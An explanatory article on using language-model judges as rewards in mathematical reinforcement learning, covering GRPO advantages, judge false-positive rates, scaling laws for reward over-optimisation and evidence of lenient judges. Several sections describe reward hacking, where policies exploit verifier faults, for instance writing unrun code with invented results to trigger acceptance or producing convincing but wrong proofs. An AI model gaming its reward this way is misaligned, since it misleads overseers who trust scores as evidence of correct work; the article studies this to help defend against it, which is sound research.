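# AI judges as rewards for mathematical training, and what happens to their leniency

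## How a judge's score becomes a training reward in mathematics

A large language model learns mathematics in two broad phases. It first learns to predict text, including textbooks and worked solutions. In the second phase, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, an automatic procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make solutions like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy and the score the reward. The verifier, which decides whether a solution is correct, may be a short program that compares the final answer with an answer key, or a second language model, called a judge, that reads and assesses the solution.

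Judges make it possible to train on problems that no simple program can mark, including most written proofs. Their most troublesome mistake is accepting a wrong solution, because the policy is then rewarded for the error and learns from it. Researchers have only recently begun to study how much of a judge's leniency ends up in the trained model, and much of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

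### The training loop

Each round of training starts with a batch of problems. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, choosing each word partly at random so that the attempts differ, and the verifier scores them. The algorithm then makes the words of the better-scoring attempts more probable and those of the worse-scoring ones less probable, and the next round begins with the altered policy. The policy receives only scores for its own attempts, never a model solution, so training mostly strengthens what the policy already does at least occasionally.

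Training generates too many solutions for people to mark. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 solutions per problem, or more than five million solutions in total. Over that run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

That run used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that most open work on mathematical reasoning now relies on. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains an extra network to estimate what score the policy will probably get on a problem, and reinforces attempts that beat the estimate. GRPO drops the extra network and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. Let $m$ be the mean of the rewards in a group and $s$ their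 standard deviation. Solution $i$, with reward $r_i$, then has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

A positive advantage makes solution $i$ likelier, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size sets the strength of the push.

For example, a group might contain eight solutions, with a reward of 1 for each one the verifier accepts and 0 for each one it rejects. If the verifier accepts only one, the mean reward is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.354, so that solution's advantage is 0.875 / 0.354, or about 2.47. If the verifier accepts seven, each accepted solution has an advantage of only about 0.35.

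| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted solution | Advantage of each rejected solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

(Some software divides by the population standard deviation instead, which gives 2.65 and 0.38.) A rare success therefore counts seven times as much as a common one. A variant of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation, which leaves this ratio unchanged. Groups in which every solution gets the same score give the policy no training signal, since all their advantages are zero. Another variant, DAPO, discards them.

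The formula uses only the judge's scores, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a problem is so hard that all eight attempts are wrong. An accurate verifier rejects them all, and the policy doesn't change. A judge that mistakenly accepts one gives it an advantage of 2.47, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the policy moves towards a wrong solution. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

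GRPO slows changes to the policy in two ways. It clips each update, so that a single step cannot reinforce a solution without limit, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The strength of that penalty varies a lot. Its coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. Both mechanisms act on correct and incorrect solutions alike.

### What there is to verify, and what can verify it

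Mathematical training uses two kinds of task. A final-answer problem ends in a number or an expression, which the verifier can check without looking at the reasoning. A proof problem gives the statement to be proved, so there is no final answer to compare, and the verifier has to assess the proof itself.

The standard tool for checking final answers is a rule-based verifier, a program that extracts the answer from the end of the solution, standardizes its notation and tests whether it equals the known correct answer, called the reference. These verifiers seldom accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones. For example, a verifier may reject 0.5π when the reference is 90°, or "3 hours" when the reference is "180 minutes". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular verifiers on solutions from a strong open model. More than 99% of the answers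 they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. That share was higher on harder datasets and when stronger models wrote the solutions.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 responses that one rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were right, and a manual check of 200 of these cases found one mistake. This figure does not conflict with the 14%, which is a share of correct answers rather than of rejections. The usual causes of the wrongful rejections were ordinary words mixed into the answer, formatting, and differences of notation, such as an interval instead of an inequality.

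Rule-based checkers are less reliable when answers are more complicated than a number. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) examines answers that are matrices, sets or piecewise functions. In 168 cases where a common rule-based checker disagreed with a judge, OpenAI's o3, human labellers sided with the judge 94% of the time. The sample contains only disagreements, so it shows which of the two to trust when they differ, but little about how often the checker fails overall.

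Lean, the best-known formal proof checker, is a language in which a mathematician or a model writes a proof so explicitly that a small program can check every inference. This comes close to ruling out invalid steps. But mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, so someone has to translate the problem into Lean before the program can check a proof of it. The program certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and a bad translation can leave that statement trivial or different from the intended one. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks with 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements and statements that nobody could prove.

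There are two arguments for using judges. On final-answer problems, a judge can accept correct answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which the judge checks only the answers that the rules have rejected. On proofs, the argument is stronger because there is often no alternative. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why final-answer rewards fall short: a model can reach the right answer through bad logic or lucky errors, and many theorem-proving tasks have no final answer.

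The first of those reasons means that what counts as a verifier error depends on the designer's goal. Rewarding a right answer reached through broken reasoning is correct if the goal is correct answers, but a mistake if the goal is valid reasoning. A rule-based checker that looks flawless at judging answers can therefore be quite lenient about reasoning.

Judges also differ in the information they receive. Some receive a reference answer or solution along with the policy's attempt. On a final-answer problem, such a judge only has to decide whether two expressions are equivalent. A reference-free judge receives only the problem and the attempt, so it has to check whether the mathematics is right, which may be about as hard as solving the problem. A reference helps less with proofs, because a correct proof may differ greatly from the reference.

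### The forms a judge's score takes

The simplest score is a yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. A finer score expresses the judge's degree of confidence. *V1* (2026) prompts the judge for a whole number from 1 to 10, where 10 means certainly correct and 5 means uncertain. Developers can also use the probability the judge assigns to the solution being correct, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trains a policy on a reward of this kind.

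Proofs more often get points on a rubric, usually from a judge that acts as a grader. Shao and colleagues' grader gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) includes a prompt for grading on the 0–7 scale used in mathematical olympiads, with a reference solution and a marking scheme described as advisory.

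The last common form is a preference, where the judge compares two solutions and either picks the better one or gives scores. To turn preferences into rewards, one scheme that Aggarwal and colleagues describe has the judge compare every pair of solutions in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position. Each solution's reward is its average score. This takes 56 comparisons for a group of eight solutions. Another scheme takes only 14 by comparing every other solution with a single randomly chosen one.

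The effect of leniency depends on the form of the score. If a grader gives every proof in a group one point too many, the group mean also rises by one point, and each proof's advantage does not change. Leniency changes the training only when it is uneven, so that some flawed proofs gain more than other proofs. Preferences have no absolute level to inflate, and the corresponding error is to rank a wrong solution above a right one.

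### Early history, 2021–2025

Learned verifiers in mathematics were first used to choose among solutions, without reinforcement learning. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a model write 100 solutions to a school-level problem and used a second model, trained to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, to pick one. This improved accuracy about as much as using a model 30 times the size. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, which they attributed to a wide enough search finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) scored single steps instead of whole solutions. They trained a reward model on 800,000 human labels of single steps, and the solutions it chose were right on 78.2% of a sample of competition problems.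 They too used the model only for selection and deliberately left out reinforcement learning.

*DeepSeekMath* then put a learned reward model inside the training loop. GRPO was thus designed with a fallible scorer in mind, and one version of the method kept retraining the reward model because an old one may no longer suit a policy that has changed. In *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), the company instead used rules for mathematics and avoided learned reward models for all reasoning tasks. Its developers had seen such models lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy gains reward through the reward model's errors instead of through correct work. Retraining the models also takes computing power and complicates the process. The developers did use learned reward models for general helpfulness, which rules could not score, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.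 Ten months later, the company was training a model to write proofs, with a judge as the source of reward.

### Measuring leniency

Leniency is a judge's tendency to accept wrong work or to give it too many points. For yes-or-no judges two rates describe it. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. Computing either requires gold labels, meaning correctness labels from a trusted source that play no part in the reward. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 solutions, of which 400 are correct:

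| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Wrong solutions | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| All solutions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The judge accepts 380 of the 400 correct solutions, a true positive rate (TPR) of 95%, and 120 of the 600 incorrect ones, a false positive rate (FPR) of 20%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) writes the FPR as $\Pr(\tilde{R}=1 \mid R^*=0)$, where $R^*$ is the true verdict and $\tilde{R}$ is the verifier's. When a judge awards points instead of a verdict, the counterpart of the FPR is how far its score exceeds a human expert's.

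The judge in the table accepts 50% of the solutions, while the policy's true accuracy is 40%. The 10-percentage-point difference is the judge–truth gap. This gap is easy to track during training but somewhat crude, because wrongly rejected solutions offset wrongly accepted ones, so a judge that often errs in both directions can have no gap.

The judge in the table has an FPR of 20%, and 24% of the solutions it rewards are wrong. If the same judge grades harder problems, on which only 100 of the 1,000 solutions are correct, it accepts 95 of those and 180 of the 900 wrong ones. About 65% of the rewarded solutions are then wrong, although the judge is no more lenient than before. Hard problems are also where developers most want the policy to improve.

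A judge's FPR also depends on which wrong solutions it grades. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free verifier whose FPR rose from 32% to 83% as the model that wrote the solutions got stronger. They point out that nearly all published error rates come from fixed collections of solutions, whereas in training the solutions change as the policy changes. A judge that accepts one in five of the policy's errors early in training may accept far more later if the policy drifts towards errors that the judge misses.

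### What "inheriting leniency" can mean

A trained model may inherit its judge's leniency in the weak sense that it keeps the errors the judge passes. Suppose a policy habitually divides by an expression without checking that it is not zero. If all eight attempts at a problem contain this error and the judge accepts them all, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the habit remains. A stricter verifier might have trained it away. Detecting this requires comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained on accurate rewards, because a comparison with an earlier version of itself would show no change.

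A stronger claim is that training makes the policy commit these errors more often. For this to happen, attempts that contain the error must be accepted more often than the policy's other attempts at the same problem. This is plausible on hard problems, where a confident argument with a hidden gap may do better than an openly incomplete one. The most dramatic reported cases of inheritance are also of this kind. In one run in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at 0.20. Evidence for the claim would be a gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy that widens during training, or a direct count showing that the error is more frequent after training than before.

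A policy trained on a lenient judge's scores may also become a lenient judge itself. Shao and colleagues, for example, start their proof writer from the parameters of their verifier, and from the second round on they start the next verifier from a model that combines both abilities. Leniency could carry over from round to round in this way even if the proofs themselves looked fine. The test is to have the model judge a fixed set of solutions before and after its training as a policy and compare the two false-positive rates.

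If a policy's leniency was not measured before training, finding it lenient afterwards is only weak evidence that it learned this from the judge. Shao and colleagues observe that models trained only on final answers, without a judge, also tend to declare flawed proofs valid. And if the policy and the judge start from the same base model, a setting Aggarwal and colleagues call self-rewarding, they may share blind spots before training begins. Judges can also pass on excess caution instead of leniency: *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes how a doubt shared by several judges becomes a refusal to answer in the model they train, even when the judges are combined into a jury.

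## What theory predicts when a model is trained against a lenient judge

### The judge–truth gap and its ceiling

The solutions a judge accepts are partly correct ones that it recognises and partly wrong ones that it lets through. If the policy's accuracy is $a$, the acceptance rate is therefore $a \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-a) \cdot \text{FPR}$. Subtracting the accuracy gives the judge–truth gap:

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,(1-\text{TPR})$$

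The first term is the share of all solutions that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. In the earlier example, the policy was right 40% of the time, and the judge had a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 20%. The first term is then 12 points and the second is 2, which gives the 10-point gap.

Zhou derives from this formula that the gap is at most $1-a$, because the FPR cannot exceed 1 and the second term cannot be negative. The gap can be at most 10 points for a policy that is right 90% of the time, but up to 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time. One of Zhou's policies was right 20.9% of the time before training, which put its ceiling at 79.1 points, and its gap reached 73.5.

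When acceptance and accuracy are measured at the same time, the gap between them cannot exceed 100% minus accuracy, because acceptance cannot exceed 100%. This bound is a forecast only when it uses the accuracy from before training, which assumes that training doesn't change accuracy. If accuracy falls, the gap can grow beyond the original bound.

Weak policies and hard problems are the most exposed to a lenient judge, partly because of the ceiling and partly because GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly. An accepted error therefore earns the largest advantage on problems that the policy seldom or never solves. If the policy never solves a problem and the judge accepts each wrong solution with a probability of 20%, the judge will accept at least one of eight attempts about 83% of the time, and nearly every such group will update the policy. Whether these updates cancel out or add up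 depends on what kind of errors the judge makes.

### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between random and systematic verifier errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the solution is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the problem or solution, such as a keyword, a format or a style of argument. The policy can learn to produce the features that trigger systematic errors, so the rates of these errors can change during training. Random error rates stay constant because there are no such features to learn.

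If the verifier's errors are purely random, a correct solution receives an average reward equal to the TPR, and a wrong one receives an average reward equal to the FPR. The difference, TPR − FPR, is called Youden's index, or $J$. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, and negative for one that accepts wrong solutions more often than correct ones. When $J$ is between 0 and 1, correct solutions still receive more reward on average, but by a smaller margin than with a perfect verifier.

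The judge's errors weaken training more when the problems are harder. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that under GRPO with large groups, the expected advantage of a correct solution exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. For the judge above, $J$ is 0.75. When 40% of the model's solutions are correct, the difference in advantage is 1.50, compared with 2.04 under a perfect verifier, so the judge's errors remove about a quarter of the training signal. When only 10% are correct, the difference is 1.68, compared with 3.33, so the errors remove about half.

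Systematic errors by the judge can cause training to move the model away from correct answers. If the judge accepts some recognisable kind of wrong answer more often than it accepts correct work, training favours that kind, however low the average false positive rate is. The average may well be low at first, since it also includes the wrong answers that the judge rejects.

### An example: repeated retraining on accepted solutions

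A simple calculation shows how this plays out over time. A policy writes many solutions, the judge discards those it rejects, and the developers retrain the policy until its output has the same mix as the accepted solutions. Then they repeat the process with the same judge. At the start:

- 30% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of these.
- 60% are plainly wrong, and it accepts 10%.
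- 10% are wrong but plausible, and it accepts 95%.

Each round multiplies the share of each kind by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The last column repeats the calculation with the judge accepting 85% of the plausible errors instead of 95%.

| Rounds of retraining | Correct | Plausible but wrong | Judge accepts | Judge's FPR | Correct, if 85% of plausible errors pass |
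|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 42.5% | 22% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 22% | 79.8% | 62% | 65% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% | 89.9% | 90% | 76% |
| 3 | 72% | 28% | 91.2% | 94% | 78% |
| 10 | 64% | 36% | 91.8% | 95% | 84% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 92.5% | 95% | 90% |
| 50 | 17% | 83% | 94.2% | 95% | 98% |

The first two rounds remove nearly all the plainly wrong solutions and more than double accuracy. After that, nearly all the remaining solutions are either correct or plausible but wrong, and the ratio of plausible to correct solutions grows by about 5.6% every round (0.95 / 0.90). There are a third as many plausible solutions as correct ones at the start, and equal numbers after about 20 rounds. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see no sign of trouble. By round 50 the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy is 77 points, more than the 70-point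 maximum that the initial accuracy of 30% would have suggested.

The judge in this example treats each kind of solution the same way in round 50 as in round 0, but the mix of wrong solutions changes, which raises the overall FPR from 22% to 95%. Accuracy improves in a given round if and only if the TPR exceeds the FPR for the current policy. Accuracy peaks between the second and third rounds, when the FPR passes 90%.

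When plausible errors are accepted 85% of the time, they become less common relative to correct solutions in each round, and accuracy approaches 100%. The two judges are almost impossible to tell apart before training. If each graded 1,000 of the initial policy's solutions, the first would accept about 155 of the 700 wrong ones and the second about 145, a difference well within sampling error. To distinguish the judges, an audit would have to measure the acceptance rate for plausible errors separately and compare it with the rate for correct solutions.

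This highly simplified example assumes that the policy reproduces the accepted mix exactly and never produces a new kind of error. Its rounds do not correspond to GRPO steps. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, the push on a kind of answer is proportional to how common it already is, so a rare error would spread more slowly than in the table.

### Scaling laws for learned reward models

Experiments with reward models trained on preferences had shown the same rise and fall years earlier. The standard source is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring over-optimisation properly takes an enormous number of human judgements, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores defined which answers were better. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to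 train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score. The tasks were general written instructions, not mathematics.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy itself stays fixed, and the proxy picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score trains the policy, here with proximal policy optimisation. They measured how far each method had moved from the initial policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed two curves:

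$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much true improvement the proxy delivers at first, and $\beta$ how quickly that improvement wears off. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results at $n$ = 60,000.

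Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. As the proxy grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all sizes, so a larger proxy mainly made the gold score peak higher and at a greater distance. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a penalty on KL divergence acted like stopping early and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the penalty may depend on their settings.

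Their explanation of the decline resembles the distinction between random and systematic errors. Suppose that the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for positive noise, so the gold score still rises, but by less than the proxy's. Such noise can therefore explain a smaller gain than expected, but not a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, for which its score no longer tracks quality.

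Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, fill in the role of the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. In their theoretical model, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use up. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation has nothing left to gain and can do harm. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons fit the predicted dependence on $M$ well. They don't settle the exact form, though, because plain $\log M$ fits the smallest proxies about equally well. The practical message is the same either way: returns on data diminish very quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by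 only about 40%. These experiments used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy.

### What does not carry over to prompted judges

Several of the assumptions behind these curves fail when the judge is a language model prompted to mark mathematics.

The proxies in both studies learned from gold labels on the kind of answers the policy writes. A prompted judge has usually had no such training, so there is no $M$ to put into the formula. Its errors come from its general training and its prompt, and more comparisons will therefore improve it only if the developers train it on them.

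A learned reward model also gives a score with no fixed upper limit, so the policy can keep raising it. A yes-or-no judge can at most accept everything. Once it accepts all the solutions in a group, every advantage is zero, so the policy stops learning from that problem. The damage may then level off where the fitted curves would keep falling. Judges that award points on a proof fall between the two, since their scale is finer than yes-or-no but still has a maximum.

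It is also doubtful that the law for reward-model size applies to prompted judges, because Gao and colleagues' proxies all had the same architecture and gave a score without writing out any reasoning. A prompted judge can work through the problem first or compare the solution with a reference answer, and these choices may matter more than its size. For instance, Zhou derives a separate limit on the false positive rate of a judge that commits to its own answer before using the policy's answer.

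The curves' horizontal axis, which is based on KL divergence, is also hard to transfer. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a comparable change in reward, and they advise against using it to compare methods. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might break down for policies that can. The policies that now write competition proofs are much stronger than theirs.

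The qualitative warning does carry over. True quality can rise with the reward for a while and then fall as the reward keeps climbing. The fitted coefficients don't predict when this will happen with a particular judge.

### Theory for noisy verifiers

Work published in 2026 deals with GRPO and yes-or-no rewards directly. The most developed theory is that of Rad and colleagues, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. They group a model's possible answers to a problem into a limited number of recurring approaches, some correct and some wrong, and ask how the probability of each changes during training. In the simplest case there is one correct and one wrong approach. If $p$ is the probability of the wrong one and $\eta$ the learning rate, then

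$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor on the right except $J$ is positive when $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of $J$ determines the outcome. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers disappear. If it is zero, there is no systematic movement, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues use the phrase "rate, not fate" to summarise the result that noise affects how long this takes but not where it ends.

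They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 programming problems and randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. They used no KL penalty and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| $J$ | TPR | FPR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
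| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at $J = 0$ is clear. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is surprisingly severe for such a slight disadvantage, but part of it may come from answers being cut off. Rad and colleagues note that failing models can produce longer answers, and that their software gives cut-off answers no reward, which would lower $J$ further. The claim that noisy training eventually catches up has less support, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and where they would have ended up is unknown.

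Of the two runs with $J = 0.3$, the one whose verifier wrongly rejected most correct solutions did slightly better than the one whose verifier wrongly accepted most wrong ones. Rad and colleagues relate this to the theory's predictions for late training, but under those predictions errors should disappear faster when the verifier never rejects correct work. The factor $\sigma$ in the same theory explains the result better. At the starting accuracy, the strict verifier accepts only about 4% of solutions, so an accepted one stands out. The lenient verifier accepts about 74%, so a correct solution stands out much less. In large groups, $J/\sigma$ is 1.56 for the strict verifier and 0.68 for the lenient one. In the experiment's groups of eight, the difference is smaller but still favours the strict verifier.

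### When the guarantees fail

The most important assumption behind "rate, not fate" is that all wrong answers to a problem have the same expected advantage. This holds when the judge's errors are random, but not when the judge is more likely to accept a particular kind of wrong answer. Methods that correct the training signal for known error rates, such as those in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, rest on a similar assumption. The theory allows $J$ to change over time, but this helps little in practice, as the retraining example shows when $J$ falls from 0.68 to below zero in three rounds.

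Other conditions matter even when the errors are random. The policy must solve the problem at least occasionally, because training cannot strengthen a correct approach that the policy never tries. The updates must be small and based on fresh samples. Training must last long enough for the slower runs to catch up, and there must be no penalty for drifting from the initial model. With such a penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance. For a given penalty, that point depends on $J$ and on the spread of the rewards, so noise can lower the final accuracy however long training lasts. GRPO normally includes this penalty, so this limitation applies to much of ordinary practice.

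Some results reviewed by Gupta and Joshi fit the theory and others don't. In one study, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 72.0% on a standard set of competition problems after training with inverted rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed with only 30% inverted, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts nothing worse than slow learning. In another study, random rewards, for which $J$ is zero, improved a Qwen math model by 21.4 points on the same problems, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gain mostly did not transfer to other model families, and its cause is disputed. Proposed explanations include test problems in the model's earlier training data and a side effect of GRPO's clipping that strengthens the model's existing behavior.

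Egashira and colleagues provide the most direct test of systematic errors. They trained two small models on arithmetic problems with long decimals, a task on which a program can always determine the right answer, and built specific faults into the verifier. With an accurate verifier, both models improved from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors at moderate rates mostly delayed this. Systematic rejection of correct answers also did little lasting harm, even when the verifier rejected everything it classified as English. (One of the models learned to answer in Chinese.)

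Systematic acceptance of wrong answers was far more damaging. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, and accuracy stalled. In other runs, it accepted any solution that contained a certain word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi, when the word was "Certainly", but fell to 0.6% when it was "python". The models opened with "Certainly" and then mostly reasoned correctly, whereas to include "python" they wrote code that was never run and followed it with an invented result.

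The collapse is troubling for the theory. The verifier in these runs accepted every correct answer, so its TPR was 100% and $J$ could never become negative, meaning that it never accepted faulty solutions more often than correct ones. Accuracy collapsed anyway because training can only make a policy use some habits more than others, and no habit guarantees a correct answer. Careful arithmetic was right about a fifth of the time at first, whereas writing "python" earned the reward every time. The theory therefore needs to compare how often the judge accepts the results of each habit, including the attempts in which a good habit fails. This gives another reason why hard problems are dangerous. Careful work succeeds less often on them, so the judge can accept a bad habit less often and still reward it more than careful work.

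Egashira and colleagues propose a measure called conditional advantage to predict which faults lead to collapse. It is the average advantage that solutions containing a given pattern would have received from an accurate verifier. A positive value means that solutions with the pattern tend to be better than the others. They rewarded various three-token sequences, one per training run, and found that the outcome depended on both this value and how common the pattern was at the start. Common patterns led to collapse if the value was negative and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative value tended to die out before the policy could learn to exploit them.

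The verifier's overall error rate was a worse predictor of how well the trained models did. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer and restricted it to those on one side. The restricted verifier made strictly fewer mistakes on any given set of solutions, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because the reward pushed them consistently towards answers that were too high or too low.

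Conditional advantage is a useful diagnostic, but it requires gold labels and a list of patterns to check, and a real judge's weaknesses are rarely known in advance. The experiments also cover only simple faults that the researchers designed. Gupta and Joshi find no theory like Rad and colleagues' that covers errors a policy can learn to exploit under GRPO, and they call this the field's largest gap.

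## How lenient judges are before training begins

The damage from a lenient judge depends on which wrong solutions it accepts, and developers rarely know that in advance. The usual first check is a fixed test, in which experts label a set of finished solutions, the judge scores the same solutions, and researchers compare the scores with the labels. No model is trained during the test, so the results describe judges as they are at the start of a training run. Most of these tests date from 2025 and cover older judges, but a study from October 2026 covers newer ones.

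### Yes-or-no verdicts on proofs

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected 5,062 proofs that six language models had written for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen people marked the proofs correct or incorrect. The markers had all competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. They marked about 43% of the proofs correct. Two people marked roughly a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, which suggests that each person errs about 5% of the time.

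Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect proofs include a statement that the model failed to solve the problem, and OpenAI's o3 wrote all but five of those. A judge therefore nearly always has to find the fault in a text presented as a complete proof.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested judges on 292 of the proofs, of which 36% were correct. The best judge was GPT-5, released in August 2025, which agreed with the human label 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when they took the majority of five verdicts. With a single verdict, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 85.4% of the time, o3 83.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 70.6%. GPT-4.1 agreed 61.4% of the time, less than the 64% a judge would score by rejecting every proof.

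GPT-5 agrees with a human about as often as two humans agree with each other, although the human figure comes from a different sample of proofs. If its mistakes are independent of the labellers' mistakes, its true accuracy is about 94%, compared with 95% for a person. That assumption is doubtful, because a well-hidden gap is easy for both the labeller and the judge to miss, and when both miss it, the judge's verdict counts as correct.

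These accuracies also don't show how lenient the judges are. Of the 292 proofs, about 187 were wrong, and GPT-5 disagreed with the labels on about 31. If it had wrongly accepted all 31, its FPR would be about 17% and its TPR 100%. If it had wrongly rejected all 31, its FPR would be zero and its TPR about 70%. Its accuracy would be the same in both cases, but the experiments with deliberately faulty verifiers suggest that the judge that wrongly accepts proofs would be much more dangerous to train against.

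### Partial credit

Assigning partial credit to an unfinished proof seems to be harder for judges than deciding whether a proof is correct. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade solutions on the olympiad scale of 0 to 7, giving it only the problem, the solution and a short description of the scale. One set of solutions was Gemini's own attempts at 90 problems from the IMO shortlist. The other came from MathArena, a site that publishes human grades for models' solutions to recent competitions, and included attempts by twelve models at the 2025 IMO and its American counterpart, the USAMO.

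On both sets, Gemini gave too many points to solutions that people had graded between 0 and 4. It almost never gave fewer than 3 points, even to solutions that made no progress. It was much more accurate on solutions that deserved 5 or more. On the MathArena set, its grade was within one point of the human grade only 32% of the time. Giving every solution the most common human grade would have been within one point 56% of the time.

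A judge like this might be acceptable for separating complete proofs from incomplete ones but still assign partial credit poorly. Partial credit is the only training signal on problems the policy can't fully solve.

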